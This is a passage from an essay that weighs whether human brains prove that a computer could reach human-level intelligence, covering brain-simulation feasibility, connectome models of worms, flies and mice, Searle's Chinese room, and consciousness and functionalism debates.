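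Protein structure prediction is even weaker evidence about quantum systems. Natural proteins fold quickly in warm cells, where large superpositions don't last, so predicting their shapes doesn't test whether a classical computer can handle the states that make 300 particles so hard to simulate. Hassabis himself suspects that some problems are intractable without something like a quantum computer, though he also wonders whether physicists will find a simpler description beneath quantum theory.

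Walczak objects in *Demis Hassabis Is Wrong About Computability* that the method doesn't extend to the problems people care about most. AlphaGo could test a surprising move by playing out simulated games, because Go has fixed rules, a small board and a clear winner. Nobody can run a simulation to find out whether an audience will laugh at a new joke, or whether a line of research will lead to useful results in twenty years. Walczak argues that people handle such questions with taste and judgement, which we don't know how to give a machine.

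Walczak is right that success at Go and protein folding doesn't show that a computer can succeed at comedy. But a comedian can't simulate her audience either. Her brain judges a joke in a few seconds on about 20 watts, so a simulation of her brain would only have to reproduce that judgement, not the audience's reaction. Walczak also concedes that Hassabis is making a claim about physics, and offers no reason in the objection to think that the physics of a comedian's brain is harder to simulate than anyone else's.

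A learned shortcut would also need training examples. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, and Hassabis says these were "just about enough".

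## Whether a working model of a brain can be obtained

A computer powerful enough to simulate a brain would still need a model of the brain that specifies how its parts behave and what state they start in. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith think nobody will ever produce such a model, and they conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

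Landgrebe and Smith first made their case in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They distinguish systems whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations from complex systems. A complex system never settles into equilibrium, its parts keep affecting one another, and its behaviour depends on context. It can also develop in new ways, so no fixed list can cover all its possible states. They count every organism as a complex system. A computer can run only the models people give it, so if nobody can construct an adequate model of a brain, faster computers won't help.

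Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, apply this to the argument that brains are physical and computers can simulate anything physical. They have three objections:

- The claim that computers can simulate every physical system is a conjecture, not a theorem.
- A simulation needs equations and measurements. For a brain described by quantum mechanics, this means the forces among roughly 10²⁶ particles, their starting state, and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has such a model or could take the measurements.
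- Even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path through an open-ended world. It wouldn't predict what happens on other paths.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that the claim that computers can simulate any physical process is a conjecture, as Deutsch himself said in 1985, but the claim about brains alone requires much less than the full conjecture. Their second objection is the important one, but it is compatible with premise 3, because they explicitly don't claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable "once known". Elsewhere in the paper they call processes that nobody can model "not computable", but a process can be computable even if nobody can write the program. Someone could therefore accept both premise 3 and the second objection, and conclude that a brain simulation is possible but that nobody will ever make one.

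The third objection is weak. Unlike a recording, a simulation of a brain that contains the right rules will respond to new inputs as the brain would have. It doesn't need to forecast the world, since people can't either. Landgrebe and Smith themselves define intelligence as the ability to respond suitably to unpredictable events without preparation. If a brain has this ability, an accurate simulation of it should too.

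### Non-ergodic processes

The technical part of their argument is about *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if following one instance for long enough gives the same average as looking at many instances at once. The two averages can differ if the process is non-ergodic.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler repeatedly bets everything on a fair coin. Heads multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average factor is

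(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05,

so the average wealth of a large crowd of gamblers grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail together multiply a gambler's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round. A typical gambler therefore loses about 5% a round.

Suppose everyone starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds. The crowd's average is then about $13,150, but a gambler with 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players hold nearly all the money, so the crowd's average is a very poor prediction of what will happen to one gambler.

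Landgrebe and Smith think human behaviour and its surroundings are much more thoroughly non-ergodic, so records of the past are never a fair sample of the future. They use this mainly to argue against machine learning, which belongs with the search for a program.

Non-ergodicity is a weaker argument against brain simulation. The bet is non-ergodic, yet anyone who knows the two factors can simulate it in a few lines of code and get both averages right. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. That may be true, but then the obstacle is that nobody knows the rules, and non-ergodicity adds little. A brain simulation would calculate behaviour from rules for neurons and synapses, without having to extrapolate from averages of past behaviour.

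### Rapaport's reply

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, reviewed the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He says "cannot be modelled" might mean either that no currently known mathematics can do it or that no mathematics ever could. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but give evidence only for the first.

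Landgrebe and Smith compare the impossibility of AGI to Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Rapaport points out that Turing's proof derives a contradiction, whereas Landgrebe and Smith derive none from the assumption that somebody has a good model of a brain. They cite the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to rule out new mathematics, which Rapaport calls an appeal to authority. He adds that prehistoric hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus, but their descendants invented it. Even the textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith rely on describes such systems as "algorithmic".

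Rapaport also denies that the model has to be perfect. According to the book, an AGI must make exact predictions if it is to replace people in complex tasks, and self-driving cars must be mathematically proven reliable. But human drivers crash, and people misunderstand puns and freeze in emergencies. A machine only has to fall somewhere within the range of human abilities, and it doesn't have to match one particular brain.

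Rapaport is right about the logic, and Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 paper, which uses the phrase "in-practice unobtainability" of models, is closer to his description than their book was. But showing that something is logically possible doesn't show that anyone will do it. A model doesn't need the state of 10²⁶ particles if a coarser description is enough, and the previous section gave reasons to expect that it is. A coarser model would still need a wiring diagram, the strength of each connection and rules for how each type of cell behaves. Whether people can get these is an empirical question that researchers have been trying to answer with small animals for decades.

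### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long, with 302 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram, or *connectome*, in 1986, after 15 years of tracing neurons through electron microscope images by hand. It lists about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 *gap junctions*, which are direct electrical connections between cells. The biologists assembled it from several worms.

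Forty years later, nobody has a simulation that does everything the worm does. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the main attempts:

- **OpenWorm**, a community project launched in 2011, combines a model of the neurons with a detailed model of the body. Experimenters had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's electrical behaviour, so the project inferred many values from other species. In the version published in 2018, signals passed from the neurons to the body but not back. The simulated worm can crawl, but it can't yet find food or learn.
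- **BAAIWorm**, published in 2024, sends signals both ways. It models 136 of the neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles. Its makers checked five neurons against electrical recordings and adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, which is the only behaviour it reproduces.
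- **Simeon and colleagues** (2024) ignored the wiring and trained neural networks on brain recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57, and the researchers estimated that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from 8,400 worms.

The wiring diagram leaves out much of what a model needs. It shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another. In 2023, researchers activated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the wiring diagram, because neurons also release chemicals called *neuropeptides*, which reach cells the neurons have no synapse with. Biologists have identified 461 pairs of a neuropeptide and a receptor that detects it. According to Zanichelli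 and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides.

This record gives some support to Landgrebe and Smith, since decades of work have not produced a working model of even the simplest well-studied nervous system. But the obstacle looks more like missing data than a mathematical barrier. Researchers can name what they haven't measured, and many of the tools are recent. Nobody could switch a worm's neurons on with light until 2005. Prediction error also falls steadily as the data grow, which suggests that the models have not reached a limit.

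The worm also supports Rapaport's point about perfection. As many as 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, yet both behave normally. A model can therefore differ from a worm in many individual connections and still be as accurate as a second worm would be.

### The fly's brain

The fruit fly is a harder test because it walks, flies, courts and fights. The FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female's brain in 2024, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, and correcting it took 33 person-years.

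Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model in the same year. Each of the model's 127,400 neurons adds up its incoming signals, leaks some of the total away, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons determines the strength of their connection, and the predicted chemical messenger determines whether it excites or inhibits. The researchers adjusted only one number, the strength of a single synapse, so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that extends the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

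They then used the model to predict which neurons would respond to different tastes or to touching the antennae, and the effects of silencing or activating particular cells. The predictions were right in 91% of 164 comparisons with experiments. This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and hard to reconcile with the idea that brains can't be usefully modelled. But Landgrebe and Smith allow for partial models, and this one is very partial. Its neurons stay silent until someone stimulates them, and it doesn't simulate learning or hunger.

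A second group, led by Janne Lappalainen, modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They held the wiring of about 45,000 neurons fixed and adjusted the unknown quantities, such as synapse strengths, until the network could detect movement in film clips. Individual cell types in the model then responded to motion much as real ones do, although the model had not been trained to match recordings. So researchers can sometimes infer missing measurements from the wiring and a known task.

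### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walked to food, stopped to clean itself and ate. According to the brain-emulation foundation Carboncopies, Eon's chief executive then seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, and millions of people saw the posts.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more modest. Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 brain emulation report, worked on the project, which joined his brain model to an existing model of the body. A fly has over a thousand neurons that carry commands out of the brain, but the project used only a handful of them to make the body go forward, turn, groom or eat. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affected the body, and described the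 simulated vision as somewhat "decorative" because it hardly influenced behaviour.

Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks how the brain model could have controlled the body without a model of the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The trained controllers did the nerve cord's job.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed how misleading such controllers can be by connecting the worm's wiring to a fly's body. Signals from 148 sensors in the body were randomly assigned to the worm's sensory neurons, and a neural network learned to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's six legs. The result walked very much like a real fly.

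Worms have no legs, so a worm's wiring can't contain instructions for six-legged walking. The trained network had learned to walk, and the worm's brain only supplied it with varied, changing signals. Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network could have supplied these signals equally well. Realistic movement is therefore poor evidence for a brain model if a trained component sits between the brain and the muscles.

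Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, ran a stricter test. He used two newer connectomes, one from a female fly and one from a male, each covering the brain and nerve cord with about 160,000 neurons. He gave them simulated senses and muscles but didn't train anything to translate between neurons and muscles. He also scrambled the wiring in some versions to see which results depended on the real connections.

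Several behaviours came from the wiring alone. Sugar on the mouthparts extended the proboscis in every run. When something pushed a leg joint, the motor neurons that resist the push became more active. But the simulated fly couldn't stand up, and when it tried to walk on six legs it tipped over. In free flight it tilted past 45 degrees within a quarter of a second. To get walking and stable flight, Muñoz Arias had to add engineered controllers that the brain model could steer.

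He offers three explanations for the failures. The number of synapses between two neurons may be a poor guide to the strength of the connection. The model leaves out learning, most gap junctions and the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond. The simulated body may also differ from a real one in ways that make it harder to control.

The scrambled networks also gave evidence about how much detail a model needs. Feeding survived when he swapped connections among neurons of the same type, but almost disappeared when he kept the connections and shuffled the synapse counts. This suggests that, for this behaviour at least, a model needs the right connection strengths between cell types but not the exact partners of each cell. He ran only five scrambled networks of each kind, so the result is tentative.

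*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick and colleagues, 2026) reported that a simulated fly with real wiring could find food by smell, while flies with scrambled wiring could not. Muñoz Arias then rebuilt the experiment, and the fly reached about 23 of 32 food sources, compared with about 30 in the original. A hand-written rule in the program slowed the legs on the side where the smell was stronger, and the brain model only supplied a number that set how strongly the rule applied. Without the rule, the fly found about two sources, no better than wandering at random. With the number fixed at 1, the scrambled brain found as much food as the real one. The rebuild didn't match the original exactly, so it may not settle what happened in the original experiment, but it shows that a comparison with scrambled wiring can give a false positive.

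### The mouse

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and no one has mapped more than a small part of its brain at the level of synapses. The largest published map, from the MICrONS consortium in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or about 0.2% of the brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The consortium had first recorded about 75,000 neurons in the same region for nearly 20 hours while the mouse watched videos, so researchers can compare a neuron's activity with its connections. Software found the synapses, and by January 2025 people had checked the outgoing fibres of only about 1,700 neurons.

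Most large simulations of cortex came before this map and had to guess the wiring. The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, built a model of rat cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses and ran it on a supercomputer. Its software placed neurons of 60 shapes at realistic densities, joined them wherever their branches came close, and then removed connections until their numbers matched experiments. The model reproduced the timing of responses to whisker movements and the effects of switching off certain neurons.

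The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this produces a brain wired realistically only "in the statistical sense". Many combinations of settings can also produce the same overall activity, so a match with recordings doesn't show that the settings are right. For example, the Allen Institute built a model of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones, and adjusted it to match the firing rates it had recorded. Researchers later compared the model with the pattern of electrical currents across the layers of the cortex, which nobody had used for tuning. The model didn't match this pattern until they changed the connection strengths and added feedback from other areas.

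Wang and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach and trained a neural network to predict how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to films. The network predicted responses to new films and could learn to predict a new mouse's neurons without retraining its core. It makes good predictions without copying the brain's wiring, so it is a simulation of visual cortex and not an emulation.

Supercomputers have also run networks approaching the size of a human brain, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe these as feasibility tests, with simplified neurons and without a real brain's wiring.

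### What researchers still can't measure

Modellers need to measure both a brain's wiring and its activity, and the two kinds of measurement improve at different rates. Mapping the wiring is slow and expensive, but researchers can take as long as they like because the brain is dead and preserved. They have to record activity in a living animal, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, even in the worm. In mice the record is about a million neurons, at two measurements a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can't resolve single cells much deeper than about a millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect any foreseeable method to record a whole mouse brain.

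For large brains, researchers will have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry. They plan to learn the relationship in worms, fish and flies, where they can measure both, and then apply it to mammals. Nobody knows whether this will work. Standard electron microscope images show little about which receptors and ion channels a cell has, although newer methods that expand the tissue can label many proteins at once.

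The list of things that current models mostly leave out is long:

- **Synapse strengths.** Most models of the fly use synapse counts as a substitute.
- **Chemical signalling.** Neuropeptides and other chemicals change how whole circuits respond, over anything from seconds to hours. Sensors exist for only a small fraction of them.
- **Learning.** Most models keep their connections fixed, so they can't form memories.
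- **Other cells.** Researchers disagree about whether glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, need to be in the model.

The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to around $100 in recent work on fish larvae. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and paying people to correct the tracing would cost $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer software could reduce the cost of correction to about that of imaging. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so reconstructing all of them would cost $8.6 trillion even at $100 each, and the images alone would fill at least two billion terabytes.

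The Allen Institute says many scientists now see human brain emulation as a matter of "when, not if", and probably a few decades away. Trends in brain mapping make that timeline believable for a human wiring diagram. They give much less reason for confidence about a working model, because nobody has yet turned a complete wiring diagram into a complete working model for any animal.

### What a successful worm or fly would show about people

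A complete model of a worm would seriously weaken Landgrebe and Smith's argument, because they say that no organism's behaviour can be captured mathematically. A fair test would put the model and real worms in situations the model's makers had never used, and check whether the model differed from the worms more than the worms differed from one another. It should also include experiments such as silencing a neuron, since the digital sphinx shows that little can be learned from natural-looking movement. If the model passed, Landgrebe and Smith would have to explain what makes human brains different in kind from worm brains.

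A working worm model would also show which details matter. If the model worked without glia but failed without neuropeptides, researchers would know what to measure first in other animals. The answers might not apply to those animals, though, because most of the worm's neurons use smoothly varying signals instead of spikes, and the worm depends unusually heavily on chemical signals outside its synapses.

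A working model of a fly's brain would be better evidence, since flies have spiking neurons and can learn, fight and court. But the human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons, and building the fly model would probably require experiments that nobody could perform on a person, such as switching thousands of individual neurons on and off. The model would show that a brain the size of a fly's can be modelled, but not whether researchers could model a human brain without those experiments.

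Neither a worm model nor a fly model can show whether the same level of detail is enough for human intelligence. A fly model could reproduce feeding, walking and courtship while leaving out some slow chemical process that matters only for remembering a conversation or following a long proof. If the worm model still doesn't work in 2040, the reason could be that organisms are impossible to model, or that too few people worked on the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world were working directly on brain emulation in 2025. If researchers measured everything on their list in the worm, put it all into the model, and found that its predictions stopped improving while they were still poor, that result would favour Landgrebe and Smith.

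## Whether a simulated brain would be intelligent

According to premise 4, a complete model of a human brain, run on a fast enough computer, would behave as intelligently as a person. The best-known objection comes from Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*. He wrote that nobody thinks a computer simulation of a five-alarm fire will burn down the neighbourhood, or that a simulated rainstorm will leave people drenched. He saw no better reason to think that a simulation of understanding understands anything.

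### Storms and calculators

The objection works for storms because a storm consists of moving air and water, and a simulation contains neither. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, contrasts this with a program that simulates the logic gates of a desktop calculator. The simulated calculator is a real calculator, because it gives 4 when somebody types in 2 + 2. Digital money is also real money, because it can buy things, whereas a simulated tikka masala can't feed anyone.

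These cases differ in what the capacity produces. Arithmetic, chess and mathematical proof produce information. If a simulated chess player checkmates its opponent, the opponent has lost, and if a simulated mathematician writes a valid proof, anyone can check it. Digestion and rain produce physical effects, which a program can only describe. Turing's calculating machine and his bulldozer differ in the same way. A rough test is whether the product could be sent over a telephone line, as a proof could. Milk could not, so Searle is right that nobody can make milk by simulating lactation.

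Some capacities require both computation and physical machinery. A computer can do a bulldozer's job, for example, only if somebody connects it to an engine and a blade. An artificial heart, by contrast, pumps real blood without simulating anything.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Chalmers holds that a simulation of X is an X if being an X depends only on how a system's parts affect one another, and not on what the parts are made of. This rule has to be applied to one property at a time, because a simulated brain could do arithmetic without having the 1.4-kilogram mass of a human brain.

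### Whether intelligence is more like a storm or a calculator

The intellectual tasks a human-level machine must do produce answers, plans, designs and explanations, all of which pass the telephone test. Most of what the brain sends to the rest of the body also consists of signals. A muscle contracts when impulses arrive along its nerve, and it contracts just as well if the impulses come from an electrode. This is a strong case for grouping intelligence with the calculator.

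Searle argues the other side with his Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book written in English. People pass in stories and questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to match symbols by their shapes and pass other symbols out. The symbols he passes out are good answers to the questions, though he doesn't know it. The man does what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

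Many critics reply that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rule book and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand a word. He says a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain wouldn't understand Chinese either, since a man could reproduce the pattern by opening and closing valves in water pipes without understanding it. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland point out that no single neuron understands English, although a whole brain does. The man's ignorance therefore doesn't settle whether the system understands.

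The existence-proof argument doesn't have to settle whether a simulated brain would have *intentionality*, the property of being about something, because Searle stipulates that the Chinese room's answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's. He assumes the intelligent behaviour claimed in premise 4 and denies that it requires intentionality. He says that his desk adding machine can calculate but has no intentionality. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that adding machines don't add and that people add by using them, but a shopkeeper gets the right total either way.

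Searle also objects to the idea that brains and computers both process information. If "information" includes meaning, he says, computers don't process it, because they only shuffle symbols. If it doesn't, stomachs and rainstorms process information too. This is a good objection to inferring that computers have minds because they process information. But the telephone test requires only that the output serves its purpose for whoever receives it, whether or not the machine understands it.

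A more practical worry is that a simulated brain might run too slowly to count as intelligent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that anyone who can't work out what is happening in time to respond isn't intelligent in practice. By the earlier estimate, today's fastest supercomputer would take 76 minutes to simulate one second of a detailed brain model. At that rate, the simulated brain could still prove theorems, but it would react too slowly to cross a road. To do everything a person can, it would need faster hardware or surroundings that ran equally slowly.

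### Replacing neurons one at a time

Consciousness is a separate question. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, says intelligence is mainly about doing and consciousness is mainly about being. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is for a person tasting coffee or seeing a blue sky. Seth thinks people conflate intelligence and consciousness because they occur together in humans.

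*Functionalism* is the view that a state is mental because of the job it does. Pain, for example, is a state that is caused by bodily damage and makes a creature try to stop the damage. On this view, pain can occur in different materials, just as a heart can be made of muscle or plastic. *Computational functionalism* adds that the relevant jobs are computations. If that is true, the right program would have a mind on any computer that could run it.

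Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends functionalism about consciousness with a thought experiment:

1. Surgeons replace one of a person's neurons with a silicon chip that responds to its neighbours exactly as the neuron did.
2. They continue until the whole brain is silicon. The person's behaviour never changes, because every part keeps sending the same signals.
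3. Suppose the final silicon brain has no experiences. Then experience either vanished when the surgeons replaced some particular neuron or faded gradually.
4. It is hard to believe that one neuron could make all the difference. But if experience faded, then somewhere in the middle a person who was thinking normally would insist that a tomato looked bright red while experiencing only a pale pink.
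5. It is very implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience, so the silicon brain is probably conscious.

In a related case, the surgeons install a silicon copy of part of the brain alongside the original, with a switch between them. If silicon produced different experiences, each flip of the switch would change the person's experience, but the person would never notice.

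The philosopher Zenon Pylyshyn had described a similar replacement in 1980, in reply to Searle. He said that on Searle's view the person would probably go on talking exactly as before but eventually stop meaning anything by it. He intended this to sound absurd. For the existence-proof argument, though, it's enough that the person keeps talking sensibly, which the thought experiment assumes.

Seth thinks this assumption is false. He cites work by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who found that some neurons seem to fire to clear waste products of their own metabolism. A chip that perfectly replaced such a neuron would need a metabolism too, and silicon isn't suited to that. *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, by Mogensen, similarly argues that even if Chalmers is right that organisation determines experience, the laws of nature might allow only neurons and similar materials to have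 the necessary organisation.

Seth's objection is stronger against chips in a living brain than against simulations. A chip would have to exchange real chemicals with its neighbours, whereas a simulation can represent metabolic waste as a number and make the simulated neuron fire when the number gets too high. This requires more computation but does not change how intelligently the simulation behaves. The absence of real metabolism may still matter for consciousness, if consciousness depends on it.

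### Seth's case for living matter

In Seth's account, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects the predictions when they are wrong. Its most basic predictions concern the body, because its main job is to keep quantities such as heart rate and blood oxygen within safe limits. Seth thinks emotions and the feeling of being alive come from these predictions, and that the underlying process extends to the chemistry by which each cell maintains itself. A computer does not have to keep itself alive in this way to run a program.

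Seth says that his view is a minority one, that he has no conclusive argument for it, and that he might be wrong. One of his reasons is that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive. This is weak evidence, because until recently everything that could hold a conversation was also alive. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's work, Kleiner takes the view seriously but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. If so, engineers might be able to build those properties into a machine.

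Seth and Chalmers have nearly the same rule about simulation. Seth says that a simulation of X doesn't produce X unless X is itself a computation, and gives digestion and rainstorms as examples of things a simulation doesn't produce. The two disagree about whether consciousness is like digestion or like arithmetic. Examples about storms can't help settle this, because they only show how to classify storms.

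### Why the simulation claim doesn't settle consciousness

Chandaria and colleagues, who include Seth and several researchers at Google DeepMind, explain that even if brain processes are computable and people can build a computer that simulates them, the computer would be conscious only if the simulation preserved whatever organisation mental states depend on. This condition is missing from the argument that a computer can be conscious because consciousness is a physical process and computers can simulate any physical process.

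A simulation keeps some features of a brain and discards others. A program that tracks every neuron's voltage preserves the pattern of voltages over time, but not the electric fields or the chemistry. It also doesn't preserve the physical layout of the parts, since the computer may store the data for two neighbouring neurons on chips at opposite ends of a building.

Theories of consciousness disagree about which of these features matter. Chandaria and colleagues sort the features into five levels: outward behaviour, computation, the physical cause-and-effect structure of the hardware, the organism's regulation of itself, and its interaction with its surroundings. A brain simulation on an ordinary computer would do well at the first two levels. It might fail at the third even if every calculation were perfect, because a computer's circuits affect one another very differently from the neurons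 they represent.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that a simulated storm is a different kind of thing from a real one, so adding detail can't make it real, and that the same is true of consciousness. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) agrees that a film of a brain isn't conscious, and that a device which copies only outward behaviour may not be. But it argues that the word "simulation" covers too many different things to settle the question, and that a machine could be conscious if its own parts had the right causal organisation. The second paper frames the question better, but nobody has a test for which causal organisation is right.

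### What experts think

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked people with relevant expertise how likely it is that "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, are possible in principle. The median answer was 90%, the mean was 86.4%, and the most common answer was 100%. The median estimate of the chance that anyone will ever create one was 73%. Respondents thought brain simulations were the type of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but that the first digital minds would probably come from machine learning.

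The survey had 67 participants, of whom 66 answered the question about possibility. Eighteen were researchers on digital minds, 18 worked on AI research or policy, 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics, seven were professional forecasters, and four reported no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad recruited them through digital minds research groups, academic networks, AI organisations and professional contacts, and by approaching people who had published on consciousness or AI welfare. They warn that the sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds plausible or important.

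The figure therefore shows that many people who have thought about digital minds consider them possible, but not what philosophers or neuroscientists in general believe. Some participants noted that "possible in principle" is ambiguous. It could mean that the idea contains no contradiction, or that the actual laws of nature permit it, which is a much stronger claim. The survey also isn't evidence for or against premise 4, which concerns behaviour.

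### Bodies, societies and upbringing

Another objection is that a brain alone isn't intelligent. *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (Gardels, 2026) quotes the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman's remark that the brain is embodied and the body is embedded in its environment. People learn what "heavy" means by lifting things. They learn language from other people, and they do mathematics with notation that took centuries to develop. A simulated brain with no senses and no contact with other people would be more like a person in permanent isolation than a working mathematician.

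Some philosophers claim that thoughts get their meaning from causal connections to the world. On this view, a state in a computer could be about kiwis only if it had suitable connections to actual kiwis. Dretske also required the right history. He held that if lightning struck a swamp and by chance assembled a perfect copy of a living person, the copy would have no real beliefs, because it had never learned anything.

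These are good reasons to give a simulated brain a body and surroundings. Engineers could do that by connecting the simulation to a robot body with cameras and microphones, or to a simulated body in a simulated room, so the same reasons don't give us good grounds to think the project is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a robot might have the causal connections these theories of meaning require, and that a machine could get the right history by learning. Searle says that if a robot with a simulated brain behaved like a person, it would be "irresistible" to credit it with a mind, at least until people found out how it worked.

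The amount of input isn't a problem either. At ten million bits a second, the figure used earlier for the senses, a simulated brain would need about as much data as a high-definition video stream. The simulated surroundings would have to respond sensibly to what the brain did, but they wouldn't have to be accurate in details that no human sense could detect. Other people don't need to be simulated if the system runs fast enough to talk to real ones.

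An emulation of an adult would start with that person's education already stored in its connections, which is one reason to copy a particular brain. A simulated newborn would have to grow up. Eighteen years of childhood would take 90 years if the simulation ran five times slower than real time, and about 82,000 years if each simulated second took 76 minutes. Turing expected that programming a machine to think would be much like teaching, but he thought it futile to give the machine a human shape and compared the likely result to artificial flowers.

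The objection is right about one careless way of stating the argument, because premise 3 has to cover every process on which human intelligence depends, including any in the body and its surroundings. The brain-only claim already allows for this, despite its name. People with severe paralysis can still think well, which suggests that intelligence doesn't depend on continual movement, although nearly all of them grew up with bodies and other people.

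### If no simulation is ever conscious

If Searle and Seth are right that running a program never produces consciousness, whether this damages the existence-proof argument depends on whether intelligent behaviour requires consciousness. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel uses this question to divide biological naturalism, the view that consciousness needs a biological basis.

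According to one version, living brains have abilities that ordinary computers can't match, perhaps because of metabolism or the quantum processes that Penrose and Hameroff propose. If human intelligence requires any of those abilities, no digital simulation could reproduce human behaviour accurately enough, and premise 3 would be false. Schwitzgebel calls this view speculative. If frogs are conscious, it implies that ordinary computers could never match even a frog's abilities.

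According to the other version, a computer could do everything a conscious animal does and still feel nothing. This contradicts none of the four premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in discussing Searle that consciousness would then, oddly, have no effect on behaviour. Natural selection acts on behaviour, so it couldn't have favoured creatures that really understood over creatures that behaved identically without understanding. Real understanding could still have evolved as a by-product of how brains work.

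On this second version, the different conclusions people draw from human existence fare as follows:

- **A digital computer could do the intellectual work of a person.** This survives, because it is a claim about behaviour. So does Chalmers's emulation argument, for the same reason.
- **The computer would understand what it said.** This fails if understanding requires consciousness, as Searle came to hold. It could survive on theories that explain meaning by causal connections to the world.
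- **A person could live on as a program.** This fails if living on means continuing to have experiences. Seth says that someone who uploaded their mind would be no more likely to exist in the simulation than a hailstorm is to arise inside a weather forecaster's computer.
- **People could build a conscious machine of some kind.** This survives, because humans are conscious physical systems and engineers aren't limited to digital computers. Searle thought that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could obviously think. Seth is more worried about consciousness arising by accident in brain-like tissue grown from human stem cells than in the next language model.

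## Whether the program can be found, and what existing AI systems show

Even if the premises are true and some program would reach human level, somebody still has to find it. Turing guessed that playing his imitation game well would take about a billion binary digits of storage. There are 2 to the power of a billion ways to fill that much storage, and nobody could try more than a tiny fraction of them. To succeed, a search needs some indication along the way of which programs are better than others.

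### Evolution as a second existence proof

Natural selection is a search of this kind, and it produced human intelligence without anybody planning it. Many people therefore treat evolution as a second existence proof. They argue that if an unplanned process could produce intelligence, engineers who can plan ahead should be able to as well. Moravec made this argument in 1976, comparing AI with flight, which birds, bats and insects achieved long before people did.

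The existence of humans shows that an intelligent physical system is possible, and their evolution shows that a search can find one. But evolution produced brains, not software, so the argument still needs premise 3 or some other reason to think that a program could do what a brain does.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of the argument:

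- **Problem difficulty:** If blind evolution produced intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by one method or another.
- **Evolutionary algorithms:** Engineers could run an artificial evolution on computers, with programs that mutate and compete, until it produced intelligence.

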